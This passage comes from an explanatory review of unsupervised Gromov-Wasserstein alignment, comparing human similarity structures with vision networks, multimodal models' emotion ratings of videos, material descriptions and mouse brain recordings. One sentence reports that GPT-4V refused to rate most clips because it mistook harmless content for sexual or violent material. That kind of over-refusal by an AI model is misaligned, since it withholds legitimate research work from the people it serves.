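The researchers do accept the second half of the hypothesis, that different structures mean different experiences, though as a conjecture. It is hard to apply in practice because the ratings are noisy and the search is imperfect. Two random groups of neurotypical people fail to match about half of the colours at top-1, and nobody concludes that they experience those colours differently. A mismatch is therefore evidence of different experience only when it is much larger than the mismatch between comparable groups. The comparison of neurotypical with colour-atypical people meets this standard, since its matching rates were far lower and its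 GWDs consistently higher than those within either population.

Allen's article also raises the holistic objection that a single difference changes the relations throughout a structure. Someone who sees red differently from other people would therefore see every other colour differently too, even if the overall structures remained the same. On this view, a matching rate of 51% could not mean that two groups share half of their colour experiences, though it would still measure how well the relations identify each colour.

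Kawakita and colleagues respond to the general problem by collecting more relations. For example, a person could compare colours with musical tones, and each added relation would leave fewer ways to match one person's experiences with another's. That would strengthen the evidence about structure, but it would not settle whether anything is experienced, because a language model could answer these questions too. Measuring the brain directly has the same limit. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* covers an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity while 15 people looked at reds, greens and yellows. The responses were similar enough across people to predict which colour someone was seeing, but Bartels said the researchers could not say how it feels to see red.

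## Object similarity in people and vision networks

The colour study could compare people only with GPT-4's ratings, because the model's internal vectors were not public. Many vision networks, however, have public weights. Takahashi and colleagues recorded the vectors that 27 of these networks produce for photographs of 1,854 objects, and aligned the distances between those vectors with human similarity judgements. They published the study as a preprint in 2025 and in *Neural Networks* in 2026. They concluded that a network needs linguistic information to match people object by object.

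### From odd-one-out choices to distances

The THINGS objects are things that have a name in American English and can be photographed. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* that 12,340 people made the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices online, about 380 each. The third picture in each choice sets the context for comparing the other two. People pair a cat with a dog when the third picture is a hammer, but they may pair the cat with the third picture when it is a lion. These context effects average out over many different third objects.

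With so many objects, any two appeared together only about eight times on average. That is too few to estimate their similarity by counting how often people kept them together, hence the fitted lists of numbers, which researchers call an embedding. The numbers in object *i*'s list *x*<sub>i</sub> are never negative, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the predicted probability that a person keeps *i* and *j* together and rejects *k* is

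$$
p=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}} .
$$

If the dot product is 0.9 for apple and peach and 0.1 for each fruit with cat, the model predicts that about 53% of people will pick the cat and 24% will pick each fruit. Fitting adjusts all the lists to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A pair with a large dot product gets a small distance in the dissimilarity matrix.

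Hebart and colleagues' published embedding has 66 numbers per object, most of which are easy to interpret, such as how animal-related or colourful the object is. It correctly predicts 64% of the choices left out of the fitting, whereas guessing would be right a third of the time. Disagreement between people limits any model to about 68%. Takahashi and colleagues fitted their own version to the same choices, starting from 70 numbers per object and adding a penalty that kept each object's vector close to length 1.

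Matching single objects requires detail within categories, and most triplets supply little of it. A choice between a cat, a dog and a hammer shows that two of them are animals, but not how those two differ. That detail has to come from thousands of other comparisons involving the cat or the dog. The triplets do capture some of it, because a larger set than the 1.46 million choices used for an earlier embedding improved the prediction of separate similarity ratings that people had given within categories.

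### The networks and their correlations with people

Takahashi and colleagues compared three kinds of training. Supervised training adjusts a network to predict the label that people gave each image. Self-supervised training uses a task that needs only the images. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that each image's vector is close to its caption's vector and far from the vectors of other captions.

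Six of the networks were supervised, five were self-supervised and eight were CLIP models. Another five were self-supervised first and then fine-tuned on labels. The last three were untrained and served as a baseline. Four of the five self-supervised networks learned by what the study calls contrastive methods. Three of these used SimCLR, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of one image similarly and other images differently. The fourth, SEER, used a related method based on clusters. The fifth self-supervised network was a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. For every network, the researchers computed cosine distances between vectors from the final latent layer.

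RSA gave similar results for most kinds of training. The Pearson correlation with the human matrix was around 0.4 for supervised and contrastive networks, 0.45 for contrastive networks after fine-tuning, and 0.5 for CLIP. The masked autoencoder scored lower, at about 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.25 after.

### How many objects found their counterpart

The researchers ran the alignment search 500 times per network and reported the plan with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance and the one with the highest matching rate. Choosing the second plan requires the labels, so its matching rate is biased upwards.

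| Networks | Correlation | Objects matched, lowest-GWD plan | Objects matched, highest-matching plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.5 | around 20% for three of eight, mostly chance for the others | around 10% or more for most |
| Supervised | 0.4 | around 10% for some, chance for most | around 10% for most |
| Contrastive, then labels | 0.45 | around 10% for some | around 10% for most |
| Contrastive only | 0.4 | chance | 1.46% at best |
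| Masked autoencoder | 0.1 | chance | chance |

The best result, 26.2%, came from a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 architecture trained on the "large" version of DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. Its wrong matches tended to pair objects with similar meanings. A SimCLR network with the ResNet-50 architecture matched none of the 1,854 objects correctly.

By the same reasoning as for the colour terms, a network that sorted the objects into 486 groups of about four and guessed within each group would be expected to match 486 objects correctly, which is the best CLIP score. A rate of 10% corresponds to 185 groups of ten. Both groupings are much finer than the study's 20 broad categories, such as animals, tools and vehicles.

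SEER's matching rate of 1.46% is above chance, although Takahashi and colleagues describe all the self-supervised networks, including SEER, as being at chance. SEER's best plan matched 27 of the 1,854 objects, whereas the best of 500 random plans would match about five. Matching so few objects requires very little object-level detail, so the gap between SEER and the networks trained with labels or captions remains large.

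The study's abstract uses the word "consistently" in crediting CLIP with strong matching at both levels. That word needs more correction, because it fits the highest-matching plans much better than the lowest-GWD plans. If the researchers had selected plans without using labels, they would have reported success for three CLIP models and a few others, and failure for most of the 19 networks that had learned from labels or captions.

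Category matching rates followed a similar pattern. The lowest-GWD plans matched around 50% of objects to the right category for the same three CLIP models, and more than 40% for some supervised and fine-tuned networks. Most other networks, including all the self-supervised ones, stayed at chance, around 15%. Selecting the plan with the highest category matching rate raised most label- and caption-trained networks above 40% and the contrastive ones to around 25%, while the masked autoencoder remained at about 15%.

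Even the good alignments matched about half of the objects to the wrong category. If the network's representations were only slightly less precise than people's, most errors should be between similar objects, such as two tools. This many category errors suggests instead that the transport plans matched some categories correctly, with much of their internal detail, and swapped others.

The study has no human-human baseline, so it is unclear how far 26.2% is from the best possible score. Researchers could easily get one by splitting the 4.7 million choices in half, fitting an embedding to each half, and aligning the two. Each half would still contain more than the 1.46 million choices behind the earlier embedding, which came close to the noise ceiling. If 40% of objects matched between the two halves, CLIP would be doing very well, but if 95% matched, every network in the study would be missing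 much of the human structure.

### Human-like categories without labels

The contrastive networks had a correlation of 0.4 with people but almost no matched objects, and their category matching was also poor. To test whether the networks had formed categories at all, Takahashi and colleagues grouped each network's vectors by hierarchical clustering and compared the groups with the categories people had assigned. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance.

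By this measure the contrastive networks did about as well as the supervised ones, and fine-tuning on labels improved them only slightly. The masked autoencoder scored low with or without fine-tuning. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, reached a compatible result with other images. They trained contrastive networks on small photographs and tested them on kinds of object left out of training. The networks' confusions among these kinds resembled human groupings of the same objects.

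A network can form good categories and still fail at category matching. Clustering tests only whether items of the same category, such as animals, lie close together. Alignment must also match each cluster to its human counterpart, using only the distances between items within each structure. If people place animals close to food and far from tools, while a network places them close to tools, the best transport plan may match the whole animal cluster to a different category. The contrastive networks could therefore have human-like categories but arrange them differently from people. The search might also have failed to find the right matching.

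Takahashi and colleagues suggest that infants could form broad categories in a similar way before they learn words. The clusters make this possible, but the researchers note that testing it would require data from infants.

### Labels, captions and training images

The claim about linguistic information depends on counting class labels as language. A supervised network learns which images belong to a numbered class, such as class 207, without being given a word such as "dog". Renumbering the classes at random would not change what it learns about the images. The labels reflect people's decisions about which images belong together, but they contain no sentences or relations between words.

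Training with labels clearly helped in the study's best-controlled comparison. A SimCLR network with the ResNet-101 architecture matched objects at chance, but its matching rate rose to around 10% after fine-tuning with labels. The labels are the most likely explanation, since the architecture and the ImageNet photographs were the same. SEER's failure supports this explanation, because SEER had learned from about a billion unlabelled images, far more than the ImageNet networks were trained on. An earlier workshop paper by Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, *Self-supervised learning facilitates neural representation structures that can be unsupervisedly aligned*, found that networks trained with self-supervision and then with labels aligned better with people than networks trained either way alone. In the larger study, this advantage over purely supervised training is small at best.

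Such labels may not have to come from language. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) produced labels automatically from the vectors that an existing network assigns to the ImageNet photographs. They found the three directions in which these vectors vary most and split the photographs at the median of each, which gave eight classes. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict the classes. They varied only the number of classes, keeping the architecture, images and training settings the same.

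Networks trained on eight classes correlated more strongly with the THINGS judgements than the same architecture trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They also outperformed every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINO models. These eight classes came from CLIP's vectors, so language may have shaped them indirectly, but the general pattern also held for classes derived from DINOv3, which learns from images alone. Networks trained on eight hand-defined classes, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors, also did better than those trained on the 1,000 labels.

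This is strong evidence that a network can correlate highly with people on THINGS without captions or fine-grained labels, but weaker evidence against Takahashi and colleagues' argument, which concerns matched objects. Training on eight classes separates those classes, which can raise the correlation without any object-level correspondence. Mehta and Bonner found that 82% of individual objects had a more human-like pattern of distances in the eight-class network. But most of an object's distances are to objects in other categories, so better separation between categories could also explain this result. Aligning these networks with the human matrix would show whether individual objects correspond. If an eight-class network matched 10% of objects, detailed labels would be unnecessary. If it placed the categories correctly but matched only a few dozen objects, the two studies' results would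 be consistent.

*Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of training a network on captions, which contain more information than labels. It compared three networks with the same architecture: MoCo, trained on images alone; a ResNet-50 trained on labels; and the image half of a CLIP model, trained on images with captions. Agreement with human similarity judgements rose in that order, on average over THINGS and two smaller sets of objects. The part of the agreement unique to each network did too. This supports a role for language, but the evidence is again only correlational.

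Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's training images are a confound, because CLIP learned from a much larger collection. They cite a study that trained a CLIP-style model and an image-only model on the same pictures and found that CLIP's advantage in predicting brain activity shrank. Takahashi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not control for training data. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found evidence that training data matters. They tested a much wider range of networks on the THINGS triplets, checking whether each network's vectors gave the same odd one out that people chose. Models trained on captions did substantially better than ordinary ImageNet models, but so did models trained on larger and more varied collections of labelled images. The models' architecture and size had almost no effect.

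Architecture does not explain the matching rates well either. The three successful CLIP models have three different architectures, each of which also appears among the networks not named as successes. The successful CLIP models differ from the rest in their training data. They learned from Conceptual 12M and the medium and large versions of DataComp. Surprisingly, the CLIP models trained on OpenAI's own collection or the largest version of DataComp are not among the named successes. All eight CLIP models learned from captions, so language can't explain why some matched a fifth of the objects and others almost none. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly found that, among models trained on captioned images, those that classified ImageNet more accurately agreed less with people's odd-one-out choices. The larger CLIP models may therefore have a less human-like geometry, although a search that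 succeeds only sometimes could produce the same pattern.

### The task, the weighting of features and the search

People in the THINGS task saw pictures and did not have to name anything, but Takahashi and colleagues think that choosing between three different objects encourages people to judge by meaning more than by appearance. This would favour networks trained with labels or captions. A lemon and a tennis ball look alike, but beside a banana most people would probably reject the ball. Appearance also matters, since the embedding includes visual properties such as colour. A fairer test of the self-supervised networks would ask one group of people which picture looks most different and another group which object is most different in kind. If contrastive networks matched the first group's judgements object by object, the present result would reflect what the task measures, and fine-grained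 alignment would not generally require language.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation of each network's vectors, which substantially improved agreement on held-out objects. This means that many networks represent features that matter to people, but other features dominate the distances. Cosine distance uses the vectors without this transformation, so the zero for SimCLR shows that its unadjusted distances did not lead the search to the right objects. Its vectors may still contain the object-level information.

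The choice of layer matters for the same reason. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the training objective. It was the output layer, which holds one score per class, for standard supervised networks, and often the layer before it for networks with other objectives. Mehta and Bonner chose a layer for each network using 370 objects and evaluated it on the remaining 1,484. Takahashi and colleagues used the final latent layer for every network, so part of the difference between kinds of training may come from how well that layer suits each kind.

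The matching rate in the first results column depends heavily on which plans the 500 runs of the search happened to reach. For several networks trained with labels or captions, some run found a plan that matched around 10% of objects, but another plan with a lower GWD matched almost none. The runs probably varied less than would be expected of 500 runs. Each started from a table of random numbers, which for 1,854 items is nearly the same as the uniform plan, and the values of ε, between 0.0001 and 0.001, were probably too small for the search to undo many early mistakes.

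Bad luck in the search can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Most networks trained with labels or captions had at least one good plan among their 500, but none of the five self-supervised networks did. The correct matching is evidently harder to find from the self-supervised distances. Without the GWD of the true correspondence, it is unclear whether another matching fits those distances better or the 500 runs missed object-level structure that these networks share with people.

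## Emotions and materials, where categories match and items do not

Asanuma and colleagues studied how well AI models can estimate what people feel while watching short videos. They aligned people with a model, then aligned two groups of people with each other in the same way to get a human-human baseline, which the object study lacks. The model came fairly close to this baseline for categories of video but fell far short of it for single videos.

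### From ratings to distances between videos

The human ratings come from an earlier experiment by Koide-Majima and colleagues, in which 166 Japanese participants watched 550 clips, mostly 10 to 20 seconds long, from genres such as horror, comedy and romance. Each participant rated only one or two emotions. A participant assigned "disgust", for example, watched every clip and moved a mouse to show, second by second, how well the word matched their own feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. Four people rated each of the 80 emotions. Averaging the ratings over people and seconds gives each clip 80 numbers, one per emotion.

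The distance between two videos is the cosine distance between their lists of emotion ratings, which ignores the overall strength of the emotions. If all other ratings are zero, a clip rated 10 for fear and 20 for sadness is at distance zero from one rated 40 for fear and 80 for sadness.

For the baseline, Asanuma and colleagues split the four raters of each emotion into two pairs, put one pair in each half of the data, and built a matrix from each half. The same person could rate disgust in the first half and satisfaction in the second. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap could make the halves look more alike, but nobody's ratings of the same emotion appear in both.

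Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts video with sound, received the same clips with a Japanese prompt to estimate how strongly people might feel each of the 80 emotions. The researchers averaged up to three answers per clip. They applied histogram matching to the distances and searched without the entropy term, so each plan matched videos one to one. They kept the plan with the lowest GWD from 10,000 random starts and counted a video as matched if its diagonal entry was not zero, which is the same as the usual top-1 rule for one-to-one plans.

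### Gemini and the human-human baseline

The clips had no category labels, so the researchers grouped them into ten clusters by hierarchical clustering of the human ratings. As a control, they compared the human ratings with a randomly shuffled copy.

| | Two human groups | People and Gemini | People and shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation on single videos | 0.313 | 0.374 | about 0.01 |
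| Correlation between the matrices (RSA) | 0.859 | 0.558 | about 0 |
| Matching rate | 16.4% (90 videos) | 2.4% (13 videos) | 1.0–1.2% |
| Category matching rate | 66.2% | 50.5% | 17–19% |

Gemini closes about two thirds of the gap between the shuffled ratings and the human result when matching categories, but about a twelfth when matching single videos. If ten categories were perfectly aligned, random matching within them would pair ten videos correctly on average. Gemini's 13 correct matches therefore require little detail below the category level, while the human groups' 90 require much more.

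The shuffled-ratings control matched about six videos, although a random plan matches only one on average. The best of 10,000 random matchings would typically match six or seven, so the control score may come from the run with the most matches. That would make it too strict a baseline for a plan chosen by its Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

The category score slightly favours people, because both human groups contributed to the ratings that define the clusters and Gemini did not. The amount of data favours Gemini, because the researchers compared it with the average of all four human raters per emotion, whereas each human group was compared with a group of only two. Gemini's target was therefore less noisy, but it still matched far fewer videos than the human groups did. Larger human groups would probably match each other at a rate above 16.4%, because their averages would also be less noisy.

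### Better on single videos, worse as a structure

On single videos, Gemini's ratings correlated with the human ratings slightly more than the two human groups' ratings did with each other. Part of this advantage arises because Gemini was compared with the average of four raters per emotion, which is less noisy than either group's ratings. If the raters' errors are independent, the standard formulas for averaging noisy ratings predict that a new pair of raters per emotion would correlate at about 0.39 with that average. Gemini's correlation was 0.374, so it did about as well as another pair of raters would have.

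This does not explain the large difference in RSA. A correlation on one video measures whether both sides give high ratings to the same emotions. The matrices record how the videos relate to each other, which some disagreements about emotions do not affect. Suppose one group rates a kitten video 60 for affection, 30 for calmness and zero for two other emotions, while a second group gives it 30 for affection, 60 for calmness and zero for the others. The correlation on this video is 0.64. If the second group swaps affection and calmness in this way on every video, all the distances between videos stay the same, and the two groups' matrices correlate perfectly.

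Real raters differ in milder ways. One person may consistently rate joy near the low end of the scale, and another near the high end. This lowers agreement on single videos but changes the pattern of distances much less. Misunderstandings also have a limited effect. Because different people rated different emotions, a participant who misread a video could distort at most two of its 80 ratings.

Gemini estimated all 80 emotions from one interpretation of each clip. If it mistook a threatening scene for a romantic one, many of the 80 estimates would be wrong at once, and the clip would move to another part of the similarity structure. Such errors affect the distances between clips more than they affect an average over individual clips. A model that misreads a quarter of the clips can still do well on the rest, but about 44% of all pairs contain at least one misread clip.

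### A second set of clips and two more models

Asanuma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,185 silent clips, about five seconds long on average, from a 2017 study by Cowen and Keltner. For each clip, between 9 and 17 English-speaking observers had chosen which of 34 emotions it evoked. The published data give only the share of observers who chose each emotion, so Asanuma and colleagues could not compute a human-human baseline.

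The researchers treated the share of people who reported an emotion as its strength, and asked the models to rate strength from 0 to 9. But how many people feel an emotion can differ from how strongly they feel it. If everyone finds a clip mildly amusing, amusement gets the highest possible human score, while a model that judges the clip correctly gives amusement a low score.

Gemini received the clips as video. GPT-4.1 received six still frames from each clip, and Molmo, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, received the six frames joined into a single image. The Gemini comparison omits one clip because Gemini rated every emotion zero for it, which leaves the cosine distance undefined.

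| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Molmo-7B-D | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips compared | 2,184 | 2,184 | 1,973 | 2,184 |
| Mean correlation on single clips | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.21 | about 0 |
| RSA | 0.555 | 0.486 | 0.229 | about 0 |
| Matching rate | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Category matching rate | 54.6% | 45.8% | 20.3% | 15.6% |
| Matching rate, best-predicted 250 clips | 18.8% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 3.0–3.5% |
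| Matching rate, best-predicted 750 clips | 7.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Gemini again placed about half of the clips in the right category but matched only 37 individually. Molmo matched six and the shuffled ratings matched five, so Molmo showed almost no agreement on single clips. The ranking reflects the models' inputs as well as their abilities, since only Gemini received the motion between frames. Giving Gemini the same six frames would show how much the video helped.

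Gemini's correlation on single clips was much higher in this data set than in the first, but its RSA was the same. For each clip, 9 to 17 people judged every emotion, compared with four in the first data set. Having more judges makes the human averages more reliable, which should raise the single-clip correlation. An unchanged RSA is expected if Gemini's errors limit it more than noise in the human ratings does, though the clips and emotion words also differ between the data sets.

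The search was less thorough on the larger set because each run takes longer with more items. The researchers used only 200 random starts for the full set, compared with 1,000 for about 750 clips and 10,000 for about 500 or fewer. They did not report the GWD of the true correspondence, so the low matching rates could partly reflect the search missing better plans. This is less of a concern for Gemini's 2.4% on the first data set, because the same search with as many starts found 90 correct matches between the human groups.

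These models date from 2024 and early 2025, when models were improving quickly. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, answered for only 507 of the 2,185 clips, often because it mistook harmless content for sexual or violent material. GPT-4.1 answered for all but one.

### Why the best-predicted videos align better

The researchers also ranked the videos by how well each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings, and aligned only the top-ranked ones. For Gemini, the matching rate in the first data set rose from 2.4% on all 550 videos to 8.4% on the top 250 and 17.0% on the top 100. Two human groups matched at 33.6% on a selection of 250 videos and 41.0% on a selection of 100.

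A rise is unavoidable, as Asanuma and colleagues point out, because the selection keeps videos for which the model's list of 80 numbers resembles the human list. If every list in one set is close to its counterpart in the other, the distances between lists must also be similar in the two sets. The search uses no labels, but the selection does, because it compares the human and model ratings of the same video.

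The shuffled control shows how strong this effect is. The shuffled ratings had no real relation to the real ratings, and their RSA over all the clips of the second data set was about zero. Over the 250 clips where they happened to resemble the real ratings most, it was 0.20.

Smaller sets also have a higher chance level, 1% for 100 videos compared with 0.18% for 550. This explains only part of the higher matching rate, because the number of correct matches also rose. Gemini correctly matched 17 of the best 100 videos, compared with 13 of all 550. In the full set, the badly judged videos distort the comparison for the others and can be matched to the others' correct partners.

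The selected scores are useful for comparing models under the same rule, as the researchers intended, although each model is tested on its own best clips. The scores don't show how accurate a model would be on new videos, because identifying the well-predicted ones requires collecting human ratings first.

### Which videos the models misjudge

To see what went wrong, the researchers looked at the 25 videos in each data set on which Gemini did best and the 25 on which it did worst. Gemini did well on videos in which a single frame reveals the emotion, such as those showing puppies playing, an operation on an eyelid, or a long-haired woman in a white dress approaching in the dark.

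Many of the worst cases depend on context. In one, a man kisses a pregnant woman's neck and then repeatedly pushes her against a wall. People reported negative emotions, but Gemini rated "romantic" and "sexy" highly. In another, a player offers a teammate a high-five and gets no response. People mostly found it awkward, while Gemini predicted interest and admiration. In a third, someone on a sled narrowly misses a car. People felt relief, while Gemini predicted amusement.

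Other videos were hard for people too. A short excerpt from a film trailer shows a couple in a decaying city but doesn't make clear whether the story is about romance or escape. If viewers disagree about such a clip, its average rating is unreliable and no model can predict it well. Checking whether the two human groups in the first data set agree on the clips that Gemini gets wrong is one way to separate the two kinds of failure.

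Asanuma and colleagues suggest that some emotions may require access to bodily signals, such as a pounding heart. A simpler possibility they raise is that people write less about these emotions, so the models had fewer examples to learn from. Training the models further on suitable examples would help decide between these explanations.

A model can also disagree with human ratings without being wrong. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, used nearly the same set of silent clips but had a multimodal model, Qwen2-VL, make 7.1 million odd-one-out choices instead of rating emotions. In brain scans of five people who had watched the clips, the resulting structure predicted brain activity better than one built from human emotion ratings. They conclude that rating scales lose information about emotion that similarity choices retain.

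That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Du and colleagues simulated the human odd-one-out choices from existing ratings, so the model's advantage could come from the task or from the model. The advantage also appeared in high-level visual cortex, among other regions, so some of it may reflect what the clips show instead of what viewers felt. Collecting odd-one-out choices from people would separate these possibilities and provide a better human matrix for unsupervised alignment.

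### Materials in pictures and in words

*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared two descriptions of the same images by the same people. The researchers photographed soaps, rocks and squishy toys, trained an image generator on the photographs, and used it to produce 72 images. There were 12 images of each material and 12 of each halfway blend, such as one between a soap and a rock.

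Sixteen participants first arranged all 72 images inside a circle on a screen, placing similar materials close together. The program then presented smaller subsets chosen to resolve the remaining uncertainty. A statistical procedure combined the on-screen distances from all the arrangements into one matrix per person.

In a second session, the participants described each image in their own words under five headings: the material's name, colour, optical properties, mechanical properties and surface texture. The researchers put each set of answers into a fixed sentence, which CLIP's text encoder turned into a vector of 512 numbers. The cosine distances between these vectors formed the language matrix. The researchers used CLIP only to measure how similar the human descriptions were.

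Averaging each matrix over the 16 people gave a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between vision and language, but only nine of the 72 images (12.5%) were matched correctly. For individuals, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.53, and between one and five images were matched correctly. Random matching within six perfectly aligned categories would get six images right on average, so getting nine right requires little information about how images differ within a category.

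The agreement by category is an interpretation of the transport plan, in which most wrong matches were between materials that look alike, such as two different soaps. The errors were larger for the blended materials, especially those made from rocks.

The material's name explains much of the coarse agreement. When the researchers left it out of the sentence, the correlation between the group matrices fell from 0.74 to 0.50. A name such as "soap" separates soaps from rocks but does little to distinguish one soap from another, because many of them share it. Telling soaps apart requires details such as how the colour varies across the surface or how its bumps are arranged, which the researchers suggest participants found hard to describe accurately and consistently.

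CLIP may also have lost some of the detail when it converted the sentences to numbers. A newer text encoder from OpenAI improved the alignment only slightly, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would be to show the descriptions to other people and ask them to pick the right image. If they succeeded much more often than the alignment did, the words would contain information that the text distances miss.

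The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a human-human baseline. Participants agreed less in their visual arrangements (a mean correlation of 0.41 between one person and the average of the others) than in their descriptions (0.57). One could split the participants into two groups of eight and align the groups' visual matrices. If only about nine images matched again, noise in the arrangements would explain the result just as well as a limit of language.

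The researchers also compared people's arrangements with image vectors from vision models. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on more than two billion captioned images, had a correlation of 0.68 with the group's visual matrix and matched 11 images (15.3%). The verbal descriptions had a higher correlation but matched nine images, and a difference of two is too small to rank them. Adding OpenCLIP's distances to a person's own descriptions improved the prediction of that person's arrangement for all 16 participants, so the image vectors contain visual information that the text distances lack.

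Newer models may capture more detail within a category. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o rated the similarity of rock images. The researchers turned the ratings into a map of 360 rocks and rotated it to fit a map based on human judgements. The two maps correlated at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.73 for texture. Since every item was a rock, broad categories of material cannot account for this agreement. But the rotation used the known pairing of the images, so the result does not show whether the distances alone would recover that pairing.

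### Why small errors mix up items but not categories

The formula for swapping two items in the three-item example extends to any number of items. Starting from the correct matching, exchanging the partners of items *a* and *b* changes the GWD objective by

$$
\frac{4}{n^2}\sum_{k\neq a,b}\left(D_{ak}-D_{bk}\right)\left(D'_{ak}-D'_{bk}\right).
$$

Each term compares how the two items, *a* and *b*, differ in their distance to a third item *k*. If *a* and *b* are kitten clips whose distances to *k* differ by 0.02 in both structures, the term is 0.0004. If they are a kitten clip and a ghost clip whose distances to *k* differ by 0.5, the term is 0.25, over 600 times as large.

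Errors of a few hundredths in the distances can therefore reverse the order of two kitten clips in one structure, but they hardly affect the difference between kittens and ghosts. If the whole sum becomes negative, the swap fits better than the correct matching. More raters would reduce these random errors, but would not help if a model consistently orders the kitten clips differently from people.

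An experiment with few items can miss finer structure. The National Institute for Basic Biology's *Asking AI to Draw a “Map of Emotions”* (2026) describes a study in which 89 people and GPT-4 arranged six emotion words by meaning. Both put joy with surprise and grouped anger, fear, disgust and sadness together. When GPT-4 arranged 99 words, differences between excited and calm emotions also appeared within two broad groups. People did not arrange the 99 words, because that would have required an impractical number of comparisons, so the human data support only the coarse agreement.

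### Uses without a known answer

Some researchers have applied the method to data with no correct pairing. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) had 18 people rate facial expressions and short phrases by how pleasant and how activating they were. They used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to compare the structure of the faces with that of the phrases. A matching rate would have been meaningless because no phrase was the correct match for a particular face. They therefore compared the distance with those from 10,000 random permutations. This test can show that two structures are more alike than expected by chance, but not that any individual match is correct.

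*Bridging subjective and neural state transitions in the rubber hand illusion* applies the method to an illusion in which people come to feel that an artificial hand is their own. The researchers grouped recordings of electrical brain activity into as many states as the participants had described in interviews, then used Gromov-Wasserstein transport to match the two sets. With so few states, there is a serious risk that different matchings will fit almost equally well. With four states, there are only six distances in each set for choosing among 24 possible matchings. Timing could provide an independent check, because a brain state and the experience matched to it should occur at about the same time.

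## What the matching rate shows and what it misses

Two similarity structures can correlate well even when the search matches few of their items, as happened with Gemini's and people's emotion ratings. Brain recordings are useful for testing what the matching rate adds to the correlation, because researchers can measure both in many brain areas with the same stimuli.

### What it adds to a correlation

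Takeda and colleagues used recordings from 32 mice that saw 118 black-and-white photographs, each shown 50 times for a quarter of a second. They split the mice at random into two groups of 16 and pooled each group's neurons into one "pseudo-mouse", with 400 to 1,200 neurons per brain area. They computed cosine distances between the average responses to the photographs, aligned the two pseudo-mice area by area, and repeated this for ten random splits.

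| Brain area | Correlation | Mean matching rate | Photographs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISam (visual cortex) | 0.6–0.9 | 100% | 118 |
| VISp (primary visual cortex) | 0.6–0.9 | 93.6% | 110 |
| VISal (visual cortex) | 0.6–0.9 | 90.2% | 106 |
| VISpm (visual cortex) | 0.6–0.9 | 88.9% | 105 |
| VISrl (visual cortex) | 0.6–0.9 | 71.1% | 84 |
| VISl (visual cortex) | about 0.7 | 47.4% | 56 |
| LGd (thalamus) | about 0.4 | 2.8% | 3 |
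| CA1 (hippocampus) | about 0 | 0.8% | 1 |

The thalamic area LGd is the surprising case, because a correlation of 0.4 suggests a fair amount of shared structure. Comparisons between different areas gave a sharper contrast. VISal in one pseudo-mouse and VISam in the other correlated at 0.77 and matched 89.4% of the photographs. VISp and VISl correlated at 0.53 but matched only 2.2%, far fewer than that correlation would suggest. VISp matched every other area at only 0–3%, although it matched itself across animals almost perfectly. Its arrangement of the photographs is therefore consistent between mice but differs from the arrangement elsewhere in the cortex.

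Similar correlations can come with very different matching rates. Takeda and colleagues found that VISl's correlations stayed near 0.7 across the ten splits, while its matching rates varied widely.

### How a small change can undo a matching

The ring of six hues shows how this can happen. Suppose that the hues are evenly spaced, except that yellow lies 0.3 of a step towards green in one ring and blue lies 0.3 of a step towards magenta in the other. The two distance matrices still correlate at 0.96. But the best matching turns the ring halfway round to line up the two displaced hues, which sends every hue to its opposite. This matching has a GWD of zero and a matching rate of 0%. If yellow had been displaced in the same way in both rings, the correlation would have been 1 and the matching rate 100%.

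The correlation hardly changes because most of the variation in the distances comes from whether two hues are one, two or three steps apart. The half-turn preserves these step counts. Only the small displacement distinguishes the half-turn from the true correspondence, so moving it to another hue switches the whole matching from one to the other.

Structures without such a symmetry lose matches a few at a time. For example, a set of 93 colours might have distances with a standard deviation of 0.2 and include two neighbouring shades whose distances to each of the other 91 colours differ by 0.05. If two matrices of these distances are identical, swapping the two shades' labels in one matrix lowers the correlation by 0.0013 and the matching rate by 2.2 percentage points. If the colours formed 46 such pairs, swapping the labels within every pair would leave the correlation at about 0.94, but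 only one colour would match.

### Near misses, floors and the spacing of items

The matching rate also counts all misses equally. In the second example, all 92 misses are between neighbours, but the score would be the same if red had been matched to green. Kawakita and colleagues took the pair of neurotypical groups with a matching rate of 38% and used the transport plan to rotate one group's colour positions onto the other's. Similar colours from the two groups then lay close together, so groups can agree closely on the overall arrangement of colours even with a matching rate of 38%.

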